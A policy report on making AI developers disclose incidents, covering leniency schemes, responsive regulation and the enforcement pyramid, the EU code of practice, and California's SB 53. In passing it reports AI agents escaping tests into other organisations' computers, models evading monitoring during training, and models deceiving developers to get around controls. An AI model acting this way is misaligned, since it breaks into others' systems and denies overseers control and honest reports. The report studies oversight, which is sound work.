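p(F + G + S)

In the first worked example, with a one-in-five chance of discovery, the firm would report only if it stood to lose a deposit of more than $54 million. Withholding a deposit is easier than collecting a fine, and a contract can set the deposit above the limit in a statute. But a firm that successfully conceals an accident gets its deposit back. Deposits should therefore work best for periodic reports, where anyone can see that a report is missing and p is close to one. The scheme is also voluntary, so a firm that expects to have something to hide can decline to join unless customers or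 governments make membership a condition of doing business.

For a mandatory scheme, Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours that protect developers from liability arising from their participation. A narrow safe harbour could prevent a court from using the report itself as evidence, while letting victims sue with other evidence. A broad one could cancel the developer's liability for the accident, which would leave victims uncompensated and give the firm less reason to prevent the next one. Even broad protection does outsiders little harm after a near miss, because nobody was hurt.

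Reduced liability would also give developers a stronger reason to report themselves than a waived fine would. If the chance of discovery is 10%, waiving SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million saves a large developer $100,000 on average, which would hardly affect its decisions. The cartel programme, by contrast, can offer immunity from fines that run to hundreds of millions of dollars and from prison sentences for executives.

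### Serious incidents or small ones

If the Audit Policy is a guide, a leniency scheme for AI would mostly collect reports of small incidents. Developers would report brief failures of a safeguard or missed deadlines in their own procedures, because admitting these carries little risk. The comparison isn't exact, since the policy's treatment of economic benefit may have discouraged serious disclosures, and an AI scheme could omit it. But developers would still fear lawsuits and lost customers, and these risks grow with the seriousness of the incident.

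The effect of leniency also depends on how visible an incident is to outsiders. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the victim may notice and go public, so the developer has good reason to report anyway. Leniency might then bring the report forward by a few days, which could help other potential victims. If a model evades its monitoring during training and harms nobody outside the company, only the staff may know. The chance of discovery might be 1%, so reporting would make financial sense only if the fine for a self-reported incident were almost zero. A confidential channel to an agency without enforcement powers would probably help most with these internal events, because it lowers the commercial cost of reporting as well as the penalty.

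A scheme could be more likely to succeed if it allowed leniency in some serious cases, which the EPA's policy rules out on paper. Kaplow and Shavell propose fining firms that report themselves more for greater harm, but still less than they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. A developer that promptly reported a serious accident would pay a reduced fine and compensate its victims, while one that concealed it would face a much larger fine. Legislators would first have to raise the maximum fine.

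The agency would also have to check firms that report only minor incidents, for example by comparing a sample of their internal incident logs with their reports. The EPA cited the number of disclosures as evidence that its policy was working, although most concerned paperwork. An AI agency would learn more by recording how serious each incident was and whether the agency would have found out about it without the firm's help.

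## Responsive regulation and its test in Australia

Leniency rewards a firm for reporting a violation. Responsive regulation extends this idea to the firm's whole relationship with its regulator. The regulator starts with persuasion and becomes harsher only if the firm doesn't cooperate. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) to settle a long dispute between people who thought firms obey only under threat and people who relied on persuasion. In the compliance condition, easy relations with the regulator are part of B and losing them is part of S, so a regulator can create a commercial incentive through how it treats each firm.

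### Firms with mixed motives

Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including coal mining and nursing homes. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, saying that the law required it or that it was best for the residents. Others provided the bare minimum of care and made as much money as they could. Ayres and Braithwaite don't take all the talk of responsibility at face value. But they argue that treating every manager as a cheat offends the conscientious ones, who may then stop policing themselves, and that trusting everybody invites the rest to cheat.

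They cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience with American price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat.

Managers in the same firm can also want different things, and a regulator can learn from their disagreements. Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors and heads of nursing take an inspector aside, say that head office had refused to pay for a repair but would pay if the inspector insisted, and show the inspector the relevant files. Inspectors who behaved like police officers heard little of this. Staff talked partly because they feared being punished themselves, so an agency that never punished anyone would probably hear less too. An AI developer's safety staff might use a regulator in the same way if they could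 speak to it without the company's lawyers in the room.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options in a pyramid, with the mildest and most frequent at the bottom. Their example has six levels:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. a temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

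The regulator moves up a level when the firm refuses to comply and back down once it complies. Fines and prosecutions are meant for firms that weigh costs and benefits. Suspending or revoking a licence also stops a firm that is too stubborn or incompetent to respond to a fine.

A regulator needs the middle levels because a single drastic sanction is hard to use. If a regulator's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, the station knows the regulator won't use it over a minor violation. The pyramid also needs a severe sanction at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise America's workplace safety agency for imposing "flea-bite" fines that annoyed firms without deterring them, because there was no serious threat behind the fines. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 would be similarly minor for OpenAI.

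Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe the top sanction is, the more cases a regulator can resolve by persuasion. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's study of 96 Australian agencies provides some evidence. It identified a group of "benign big guns", such as the central bank, which had enormous powers over banks and hardly ever used them. But the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. An agency may also leave its powers unused because it is too close to the industry.

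A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it can require each firm to write its own rules, which the state approves and enforces. It can then impose detailed rules of its own, first with discretionary punishment and finally with automatic punishment. The prospect of stricter rules for everyone gives an industry association a reason to discipline its worst members.

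Britain has put part of this approach into law. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Keith Hawkins's research on British water pollution inspectors, who relied on bluff because prosecutions led to tiny fines. In a 2006 review for the government, the lawyer Richard Macrory recommended more options between a warning and a criminal trial. The Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 then allowed ministers to give regulators several such options, including civil fines, orders to stop an activity, and the power to accept a firm's binding promise to put things right.

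### Scholz's game

The economic argument for starting gently comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who in 1984 modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each side gains by exploiting the other, but both do badly if both try it. With invented payoffs, the firm's first and the regulator's second, a single round looks like this:

| | Lenient regulator | Strict regulator |
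|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the firm and the regulator cooperate, the firm can reduce harm in the cheapest way and the regulator saves on inspections. A strict regulator may accept the firm's cheaper method and then also demand the equipment the rulebook requires. If they meet only once, each does better by being hostile, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1.

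Repeated meetings can change this. Let δ be the weight that the firm gives to the next round compared with the present one, and suppose that the regulator answers one evasion with strictness for good. The firm then cooperates if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The left side of the first inequality is the value of getting 3 in every round, and the right side is the value of getting 5 once and 1 in every later round. Scholz's example, in which a firm pays $2 million to cooperate, $1 million to evade and $3 million when both sides are hostile, gives the same threshold.

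Scholz recommended a more forgiving strategy called tit for tat, in which the regulator copies whatever the firm did last. A firm could then evade once, comply for one round while the regulator is strict, and return to mutual cooperation. It would gain 2 in the first round and lose 3 in the next, which raises the threshold to two-thirds.

| Change to the example | Weight on the next round needed for cooperation |
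|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Regulator forgives after one round of compliance | 0.67 |
| Evading a lenient regulator is worth 9 instead of 5 | 0.75 |
| Regulator notices only one evasion in five | 0.83 |
| Lasting hostility leaves the firm with −5 instead of 1 | 0.20 |

The last row gives the mathematical case for a severe sanction at the top of the pyramid. The row above it shows the main difficulty for disclosure rules. If p is the chance that the regulator notices an evasion in any round, the threshold is 1/(1 + p), so it approaches 1 for facts that only the firm knows.

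The weight δ depends partly on how likely the firm thinks another round is. Suppose an AI developer values next year's money at 95% of this year's, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the race to build the most capable systems will still be undecided by then. If it expects the regulator to have no leverage over it once the race is decided, because it will either have lost or become too important to punish, its weight on next year is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and it evades. The race may also raise the immediate gain from evasion, as in the third row of the table.

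A regulator can respond by shortening the rounds. If the race has a 50% chance of lasting another year, and is equally likely to end at any time, it has about an 84% chance of lasting another 90 days. This supports requiring quarterly reports, such as the ones Charnock and colleagues propose for models used inside a company. Shorter rounds help only if the regulator can notice a misleading report within the quarter.

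### A public-interest group as third party

Repeated contact also gives a firm time to win over its regulator. In the study of 96 agencies, regulators were more cooperative if they dealt with few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the same conditions encourage corruption and capture, in which a regulator puts the firm's interests ahead of the public's. An agency for frontier AI would deal with few firms, and would probably have to hire from them to find people who understand the models. Rotating its inspectors would make capture harder but would also break up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

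In their version of the game, a captured regulator gives weight *a* to the firm's payoff and 1 − *a* to its own. It gets 5*a* from being lenient with an evading firm and 1 from being strict, so it tolerates evasion once *a* exceeds 0.2. Some sympathy is useful because it discourages the regulator from exploiting a cooperative firm. Being strict with such a firm gets it 5(1 − *a*), which falls below the 3 from cooperating once *a* exceeds 0.4. With these payoffs, a regulator sympathetic enough to treat cooperative firms fairly would also tolerate evasion.

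Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to give a public-interest group all the information that the regulator has, a seat in negotiations, and the same right to sue or prosecute. A firm that wanted to evade the rules would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. Because the group could also be captured, they want rival groups to be able to compete for its place. The group can have interests of its own, as a trade union does in workplace safety or car rental companies do under a law on the quality of cars. An association of businesses that license AI models might serve as this group for some risks, though not for harms to people outside the market.

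Full access conflicts with the confidentiality that persuades firms to report. The group could sign a confidentiality agreement, as outside experts would under some proposals for AI. It could then no longer publicise what it learned, but could still go to court if the regulator did nothing.

### What Australian firms experienced

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the country's competition and consumer law, explicitly adopted the pyramid, so it was a good place to find out whether the theory works. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how firms perceived the ACCC's reactions, and its responses to their own reactions, throughout an investigation. They tested a tit-for-tat version of the theory and a restorative justice version, in which offenders face the people they harmed, accept responsibility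 and repair the damage.

Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit for tat occurred in practice. Where it did, they found limited evidence that it affected firms' behaviour as predicted, but not their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that restorative justice affected attitudes, but none that it affected behaviour.

These results give the theory limited support. They also show that a regulator may rarely manage to follow it even when trying to, as this one was. Measuring perceptions makes sense because a threat works only if the firm notices it, but a firm that resents an investigation may describe a considered response as arbitrary. In related research on the ACCC, Parker and Nielsen found that seeing the regulator as a threat somewhat influenced how firms managed compliance. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes. Only a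 minority of firms saw the ACCC as responsive.

Researchers found similar gaps elsewhere. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases and could not always use the one they thought best. Firms also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended to be. Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, found that Australia's securities regulator did not use its civil penalties as the pyramid suggests, although the law allowed it to. John Braithwaite, who helped create the theory and so is hardly a neutral judge, lists later studies on his web page *Responsive regulation* that he regards as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 study of companies' compliance with disclosure rules.

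Under a disclosure rule, a firm's attitudes probably affect what it puts in a report more than whether it files one. The most useful result for AI regulators is therefore the one for firms that saw the ACCC as both strong and fair.

### The compliance trap

A firm may also reject the idea that it did anything wrong. Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, studied how the ACCC dealt with cartels between 1997 and 2003. She drew on 83 interviews with the regulator's staff, lawyers and businesspeople, and concentrated on four cases that all sides considered successful.

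The fines were too small to deter much. In a cartel of fire protection companies, the estimated profits were more than 50 times the penalties. The ACCC made up for this with publicity, long investigations and cases against individual managers. In terms of the compliance condition, it used S to compensate for a small F. The freight company TNT settled for A$6 million after negotiations that began at A$23 million. A person familiar with the company's side said that weekly newspaper stories had hurt its standing with investors, and that this may have been a bigger reason to settle than the cost of the lawsuit.

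TNT nevertheless said publicly that it had settled "purely for commercial reasons" and accepted no guilt. Robert Wilson, the head of a company in a cartel of transformer makers, admitted he had knowingly broken the law, but said he did it to keep the company in business and save Australian jobs. The ACCC's chairman, Allan Fels, campaigned to make cartels a crime. Many executives thought the ACCC was treating them unfairly, and some complained to ministers. The government gave Fels a final term of three years and eight months instead of the usual five years, and didn't reappoint his deputy.

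Parker describes a dilemma for regulators that she calls the compliance trap. If a regulator avoids moral criticism, firms treat the penalty as a business expense. If it insists that the conduct was wrong but lacks political support, firms resent the regulator and lobby to weaken it. Her interviews are good evidence of resentment but can't show how much that resentment reduced compliance. Over the same decades, openly anticompetitive agreements stopped being a normal part of Australian business, and the government later announced that it would make cartels a crime.

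She doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon the pyramid. She recommends giving them a full range of sanctions, including criminal ones, because these show that society takes the offence seriously. She also recommends that regulators refuse settlements in which a firm admits a violation only for the purposes of the case. Regulators can sometimes bring executives to meet the victims. After agents misled Indigenous Australians into buying insurance, senior executives travelled to remote communities to meet the victims, apologised publicly and paid generous compensation.

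An AI regulator could easily fall into the same trap. When critics said OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A firm that believes the rules are ambiguous will regard a fine or a public rebuke as unfair. Clearer rules would remove some of these disputes. Having developers meet victims would help less, since a developer that hides a worrying test result may not have harmed anyone yet.

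### When a fine becomes a price

Fines can also weaken an existing sense of duty. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a review of more than 50 studies in which rewards, surveillance and deadlines could reduce people's later motivation to do a task. They conclude that a regulator should use the mildest pressure that works and keep its harsher powers in the background.

The best-known evidence on fines is Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The fine seems to have eased parents' guilt about making a teacher wait, because they could now think of the extra time as a service they were paying for.

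The parents' fine was very small, and a large enough one would presumably have brought them back on time. Parents also pay personally, while a company's managers spend the shareholders' money and may have treated the penalty as a business cost from the start, as TNT apparently did. Parker and Nielsen found that a strong and fair regulator improved attitudes, which suggests that the threat of punishment need not destroy a firm's sense of duty.

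The danger may be greater for the employees who write the reports. An engineer who thinks the public deserves to know about an incident could lose the argument to a colleague who points out that the company can easily afford the fine.

### Few encounters and very large harms

Responsive regulation depends on the regulator and the firm dealing with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails when a firm interested only in profit deals with a regulator once. They add that a state can afford to punish every such firm only for the most serious offences. Parker notes that the ACCC lacked the repeated dealings with firms that help both sides agree on what compliance means. AI developers release new models often, so an agency could meet them regularly over routine reports. Serious incidents should be much rarer, and a developer may have to decide only once whether to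 conceal a very damaging one.

A regulator doesn't have to start with a warning every time, which would seem absurd if the violation could contribute to a disaster. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves say that no strategy suits every case. Disclosure rules also give the regulator a chance to act before any harm occurs. It can warn a developer about a late or vague report on its safeguards, and go straight to a heavy fine if the developer knowingly hides a serious incident.

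A broader criticism is that the pyramid focuses too much on whether a firm is willing to cooperate. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, mention a rival approach that responds to a firm's reasons for breaking a rule. They want regulators to also consider how firms operate and think, the institutions around the regulator, how well the rules are performing, the different logics of the regulator's tools, and changes in any of these. If a small developer failed to report an incident because nobody there realised it counted as one, moving up the pyramid would punish the firm without explaining the rule.

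Ayres and Braithwaite allow for some of this by suggesting that incompetent firms get expert advice. But the more a regulator takes into account, the harder it is for a firm to predict what will happen if it evades the rules. Scholz thought that tit for tat worked partly because the other player could easily recognise it. An AI regulator could keep that advantage by publishing in advance which failures to report will lead to advice, which to a warning, and which directly to a fine.

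## The EU code of practice: lighter supervision for signatories

The European Union also treats AI developers differently depending on how much they cooperate. Its AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a firm that develops a model with many uses and offers it in the EU under its own name. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice for these firms. Providers that sign it have a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission expects to ask them fewer questions.

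### Duties under the Act and under the code

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier developer. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, and protect the model against theft.

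The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. It calls for a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the firm assesses and limits risk in general, and a Model Report, which applies the framework to a particular model. Providers must also state in the framework who in the firm is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

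The European Commission supervises firms through its AI Office and lists the documents they should send to that office. The following summary covers those documents and the Act's other duties.

| Document | Who produces it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Every provider | The public |
| Technical documentation | Every provider, except for some open-source models | The AI Office, on request |
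| Guide to the model's abilities and limits | Every provider, with the same exception | Businesses that build on the model |
| Serious incident reports | Providers of systemic-risk models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Safety and Security Framework, Model Report | Signatories of the safety chapter | The AI Office |
| Explanation of how the firm complies without the code | Non-signatories | The AI Office |

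Most of this information is confidential. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Pressure on signatories therefore has to come mainly from the AI Office.

### What a firm gains by signing

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty and trust than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. The Commission will focus on checking whether these firms follow the code.

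A firm that doesn't sign has to tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. The office may also ask for information and for access to the firm's models more often, because it knows less about how the firm works.

Signing could also affect the size of a fine. *Article 101*, the provision on fines, requires the European Commission to take a firm's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. It does not specify a discount, and a firm that broke its commitments might pay more.

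The European Commission can still investigate and fine a firm that signs the code, because the code removes none of the firm's duties under the Act. The Commission says the code adds none either. A firm that leaves out a chapter loses the benefits of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

The Commission also promised not to fault signatories that were still putting the code into practice in good faith during its first year. This gave signatories little extra protection, because the Commission had no power to fine any provider until August 2026. But signing was also a limited commitment, since firms can withdraw at any time.

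### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories, plus xAI for one chapter.

| Position | Firms |
|---|---|
| Signed the code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, Writer, Cohere, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, Dweve, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
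| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others |

Meta publicly refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission denies that the code adds anything to the Act, but Meta has a point in practice, because a firm that refuses to sign may have to explain every difference between its own measures and the code's. xAI said that it supported the safety chapter, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright chapter was an overreach.

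The two chapters that xAI did not sign both deal partly with training data, on which developers also scored badly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A firm may be more willing to send a regulator a confidential safety report than to disclose information about its training data.

Signing the code is weak evidence that a firm is open. Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking, signed all of it.

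### Fines of up to 3% of turnover

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to take measures the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model for testing. The powers apply wherever the firm has its headquarters, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. If T is the firm's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the maximum fine is

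the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The €15 million figure matters only for firms with a turnover below €500 million. A firm with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. Because the limit depends on last year's turnover, it lags behind a fast-growing developer's current sales.

In this report's first worked example, reporting cost the firm 21 million and discovery cost it 50 million on top of any fine. A maximum fine of 1,200 million would change the firm's decision, because it would then report even if the chance of discovery were only 1.7%.

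Actual fines would probably be much smaller, since they have to be proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which was about 0.25% of the yearly revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. The same share of €40 billion is €100 million. With a fine of that size, the firm in the example would report only if the chance of discovery exceeded 14%.

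In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Losing European customers could cost a developer far more than a fine. But many European businesses now depend on these models, so the Commission would probably hesitate to use this power over a missing document.

### How lighter supervision can backfire

The chance of discovery depends largely on the AI Office. A report by the advocacy group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A small staff also makes the code less attractive, because signing spares a firm little scrutiny if the office can't examine non-signatories closely.

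The Commission is trying to learn more without relying on what firms tell it. It is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes channels that the AI Office has also opened for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a model. These businesses may notice missing or misleading documentation when they use the model, and the Act gives them a right to complain about it.

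Draft procedural rules would help the Commission fine violations that come to light late. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years.

Lighter supervision can make concealment safer for signatories. Suppose that in the same example the fine is 100 million, and the AI Office would discover concealment 20% of the time at a non-signatory but only 10% of the time at a signatory. The expected cost of concealment is then 30 million for the non-signatory and 15 million for the signatory. Reporting costs 21 million, so only the non-signatory reports. The Commission could avoid this by reducing signatories' paperwork but still testing their models and checking their reports as often as those of other firms.

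### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the office sent the first requests for information on 24 August 2026. The date of 29 August given in a legal commentary on Mondaq can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy. Virkkunen published it on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission confirmed the requests to journalists on 1 September.

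One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing, and how firms monitor their models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, the second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. But the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave the same figure for both sets combined, so fewer companies may have received the second set.

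Regnier called them "simple requests for information" and said dialogue with all the companies was continuing, as TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports. He didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen said in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

### Escalation against firms that don't cooperate

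The second set of requests looks like a step up the enforcement pyramid. The AI Office first offered informal talks, and Mätzler calls its approach before August very cooperative. The office then sent formal questions to firms that had neither talked nor published. A firm that ignores those questions risks a fine.

But if Mondaq's description of how the office chose these firms is right, a company that had published no summary could avoid this set of questions by joining the talks. This may be sensible if the talks lead to a summary within a few months, but otherwise it rewards firms for appearing to cooperate.

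Some signatories had a poor record on disclosure. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no training-data summary in the required form, seven months after the duty took effect for new models. The researchers graded five summaries by other developers, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The best came from Apertus, a Swiss open-source project. Large companies could presumably have done the work too, so they were more likely deterred by what a summary would reveal.

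OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all signed the transparency and copyright chapters. The Act itself requires the summary, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for omitting it. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence about the bargain so far, because the prospect of easier supervision didn't get two of the largest signatories to publish the one document that every provider must make public.

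The Commission sent its safety questions to developers of the most advanced models after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic received questions even though both had signed the code. In the autumn the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

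In early December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts some research activities, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

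The Commission has therefore escalated furthest, at least in public, against two firms that signed its code and disclosed incidents themselves. That is reasonable if the incidents were serious, but other developers may conclude it is safer to say less. Virkkunen may have strengthened that impression when dpa asked her about developers' warnings of catastrophe. She said the warnings could be marketing, but also that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. A developer that expects this response has a reason to describe its system's risks more mildly.

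### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes the theoretical case for voluntary promises with penalties for breaking them. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. A careful developer pays for safety work at every step. A careless one saves that cost and moves v times as fast, but loses everything with probability d.

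If the prize is large enough to outweigh the other costs and gains, two careless developers do better on average than two careful ones when v(1 − d) > 1, or

d < 1 − 1/v

However, careless development tends to spread at higher risks too, as long as

d < 1 − 1/(3v)

The 3 reflects the advantage of speed. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against another careless one. A careful developer wins half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one. If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would do better if they were all careful, but each is tempted to race.

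A regulator could punish every careless developer by slowing it down. Han and colleagues find that when this punishment is effective and takes few resources, it also suppresses risk-taking below the first threshold, where developers would gain from taking risks. A regulator could avoid this if it knew the risk, d, but nobody knows the risk of a new technology early on.

In one model, developers choose whether to promise each other to be careful. Only those that break a promise are punished, either by the other developer or by an institution such as the EU. Developers that refuse to promise can take risks without being punished, but those willing to promise are careful only with partners that promise too. In a simulated population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever does best, most refuse to promise when the risk is low. At intermediate risks, more of them make and keep promises, and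 there is less careless development than with punishment alone, particularly when punishment is weak.

The result supports the part of the EU's approach that holds firms to promises they have chosen to make. But under the Act, firms that refuse to make these promises still have legal duties and can expect closer attention. This changes which firms sign, because under the EU's rules a firm with something to hide may prefer to sign and face fewer questions, whereas a developer in the model that wants to take risks can openly refuse without legal consequences.

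The model also assumes that everyone can see when a developer breaks its promise. In practice outsiders often can't, so a penalty for broken promises is only as effective as the checks used to detect them.

Finally, a disaster in the model costs only the careless developer. Real victims could include people who had no part in the race. If h is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of the prize, the first threshold becomes

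d < (1 − 1/v)/(1 + h)

If v = 1.5 and the harm is nine times the size of the prize, careless development is worse for society once the risk exceeds about 3%, instead of 33%. When the potential harm is that large, letting firms refuse would be a mistake, so the Act is right to bind everyone.

### Signatories and the text of the code

Critics can object that firms helped to shape the code the Commission now uses to judge them. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists model providers among the contributors. Drafting involved more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Large developers had the resources to follow all of it, and they knew much more about how their models work than most other participants did.

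Developers' involvement in writing the code is partly a strength. A rule written without them might demand tests that nobody can run, and a firm that helped to write a rule has less excuse for calling it unclear. The Commission and the member states also had to approve the final text, and the Act still applies if the code is too lenient. Meta's complaint that the code went too far suggests that developers didn't get everything they wanted, though a company lobbying for weaker rules would make that complaint anyway.

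The signatories' influence on future versions of the code is more worrying. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years and will send them any new text. If the office proposes much stricter reporting, signatories such as OpenAI or Google can withdraw or refuse to sign. Either would embarrass the office, which presents the code as the normal way to comply, so it has a reason to propose only what the largest signatories will accept. The office also chairs a taskforce of signatories on how to apply the current code, where outside researchers and consumer groups have no equivalent place.

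The greater weakness is that the AI Office still depends on the firms for information. In November 2026 several advocacy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders, saying that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a firm used and how its models performed in tests. If the AI Office could check them, it would matter less who helped write the code.

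## California's SB 53: binding developers to rules they write

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to write, publish and obey its own safety rules, whereas the EU holds every signatory to the same code. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, and clarified developers' liability for harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, with transparency in place of regulatory control.

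### What developers must publish and report

The main document is the frontier AI framework. Under the text of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. They include:

- the capabilities that could make a model a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards the developer then applies
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased models
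- the risks of using models inside the company

The act sets no capability threshold and specifies no safeguards. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

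| Duty | Which developers | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large | Review every year, publish changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time a new model is released | The public |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
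| Summary of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services |

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report can be little more than a product description, with the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains the information. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

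SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If nobody is hurt and property damage is $1 billion or less, only the last kind can apply. CalMatters notes that campaigners want a lower threshold so that the law covers more incidents like the AI agent break-ins of 2026.

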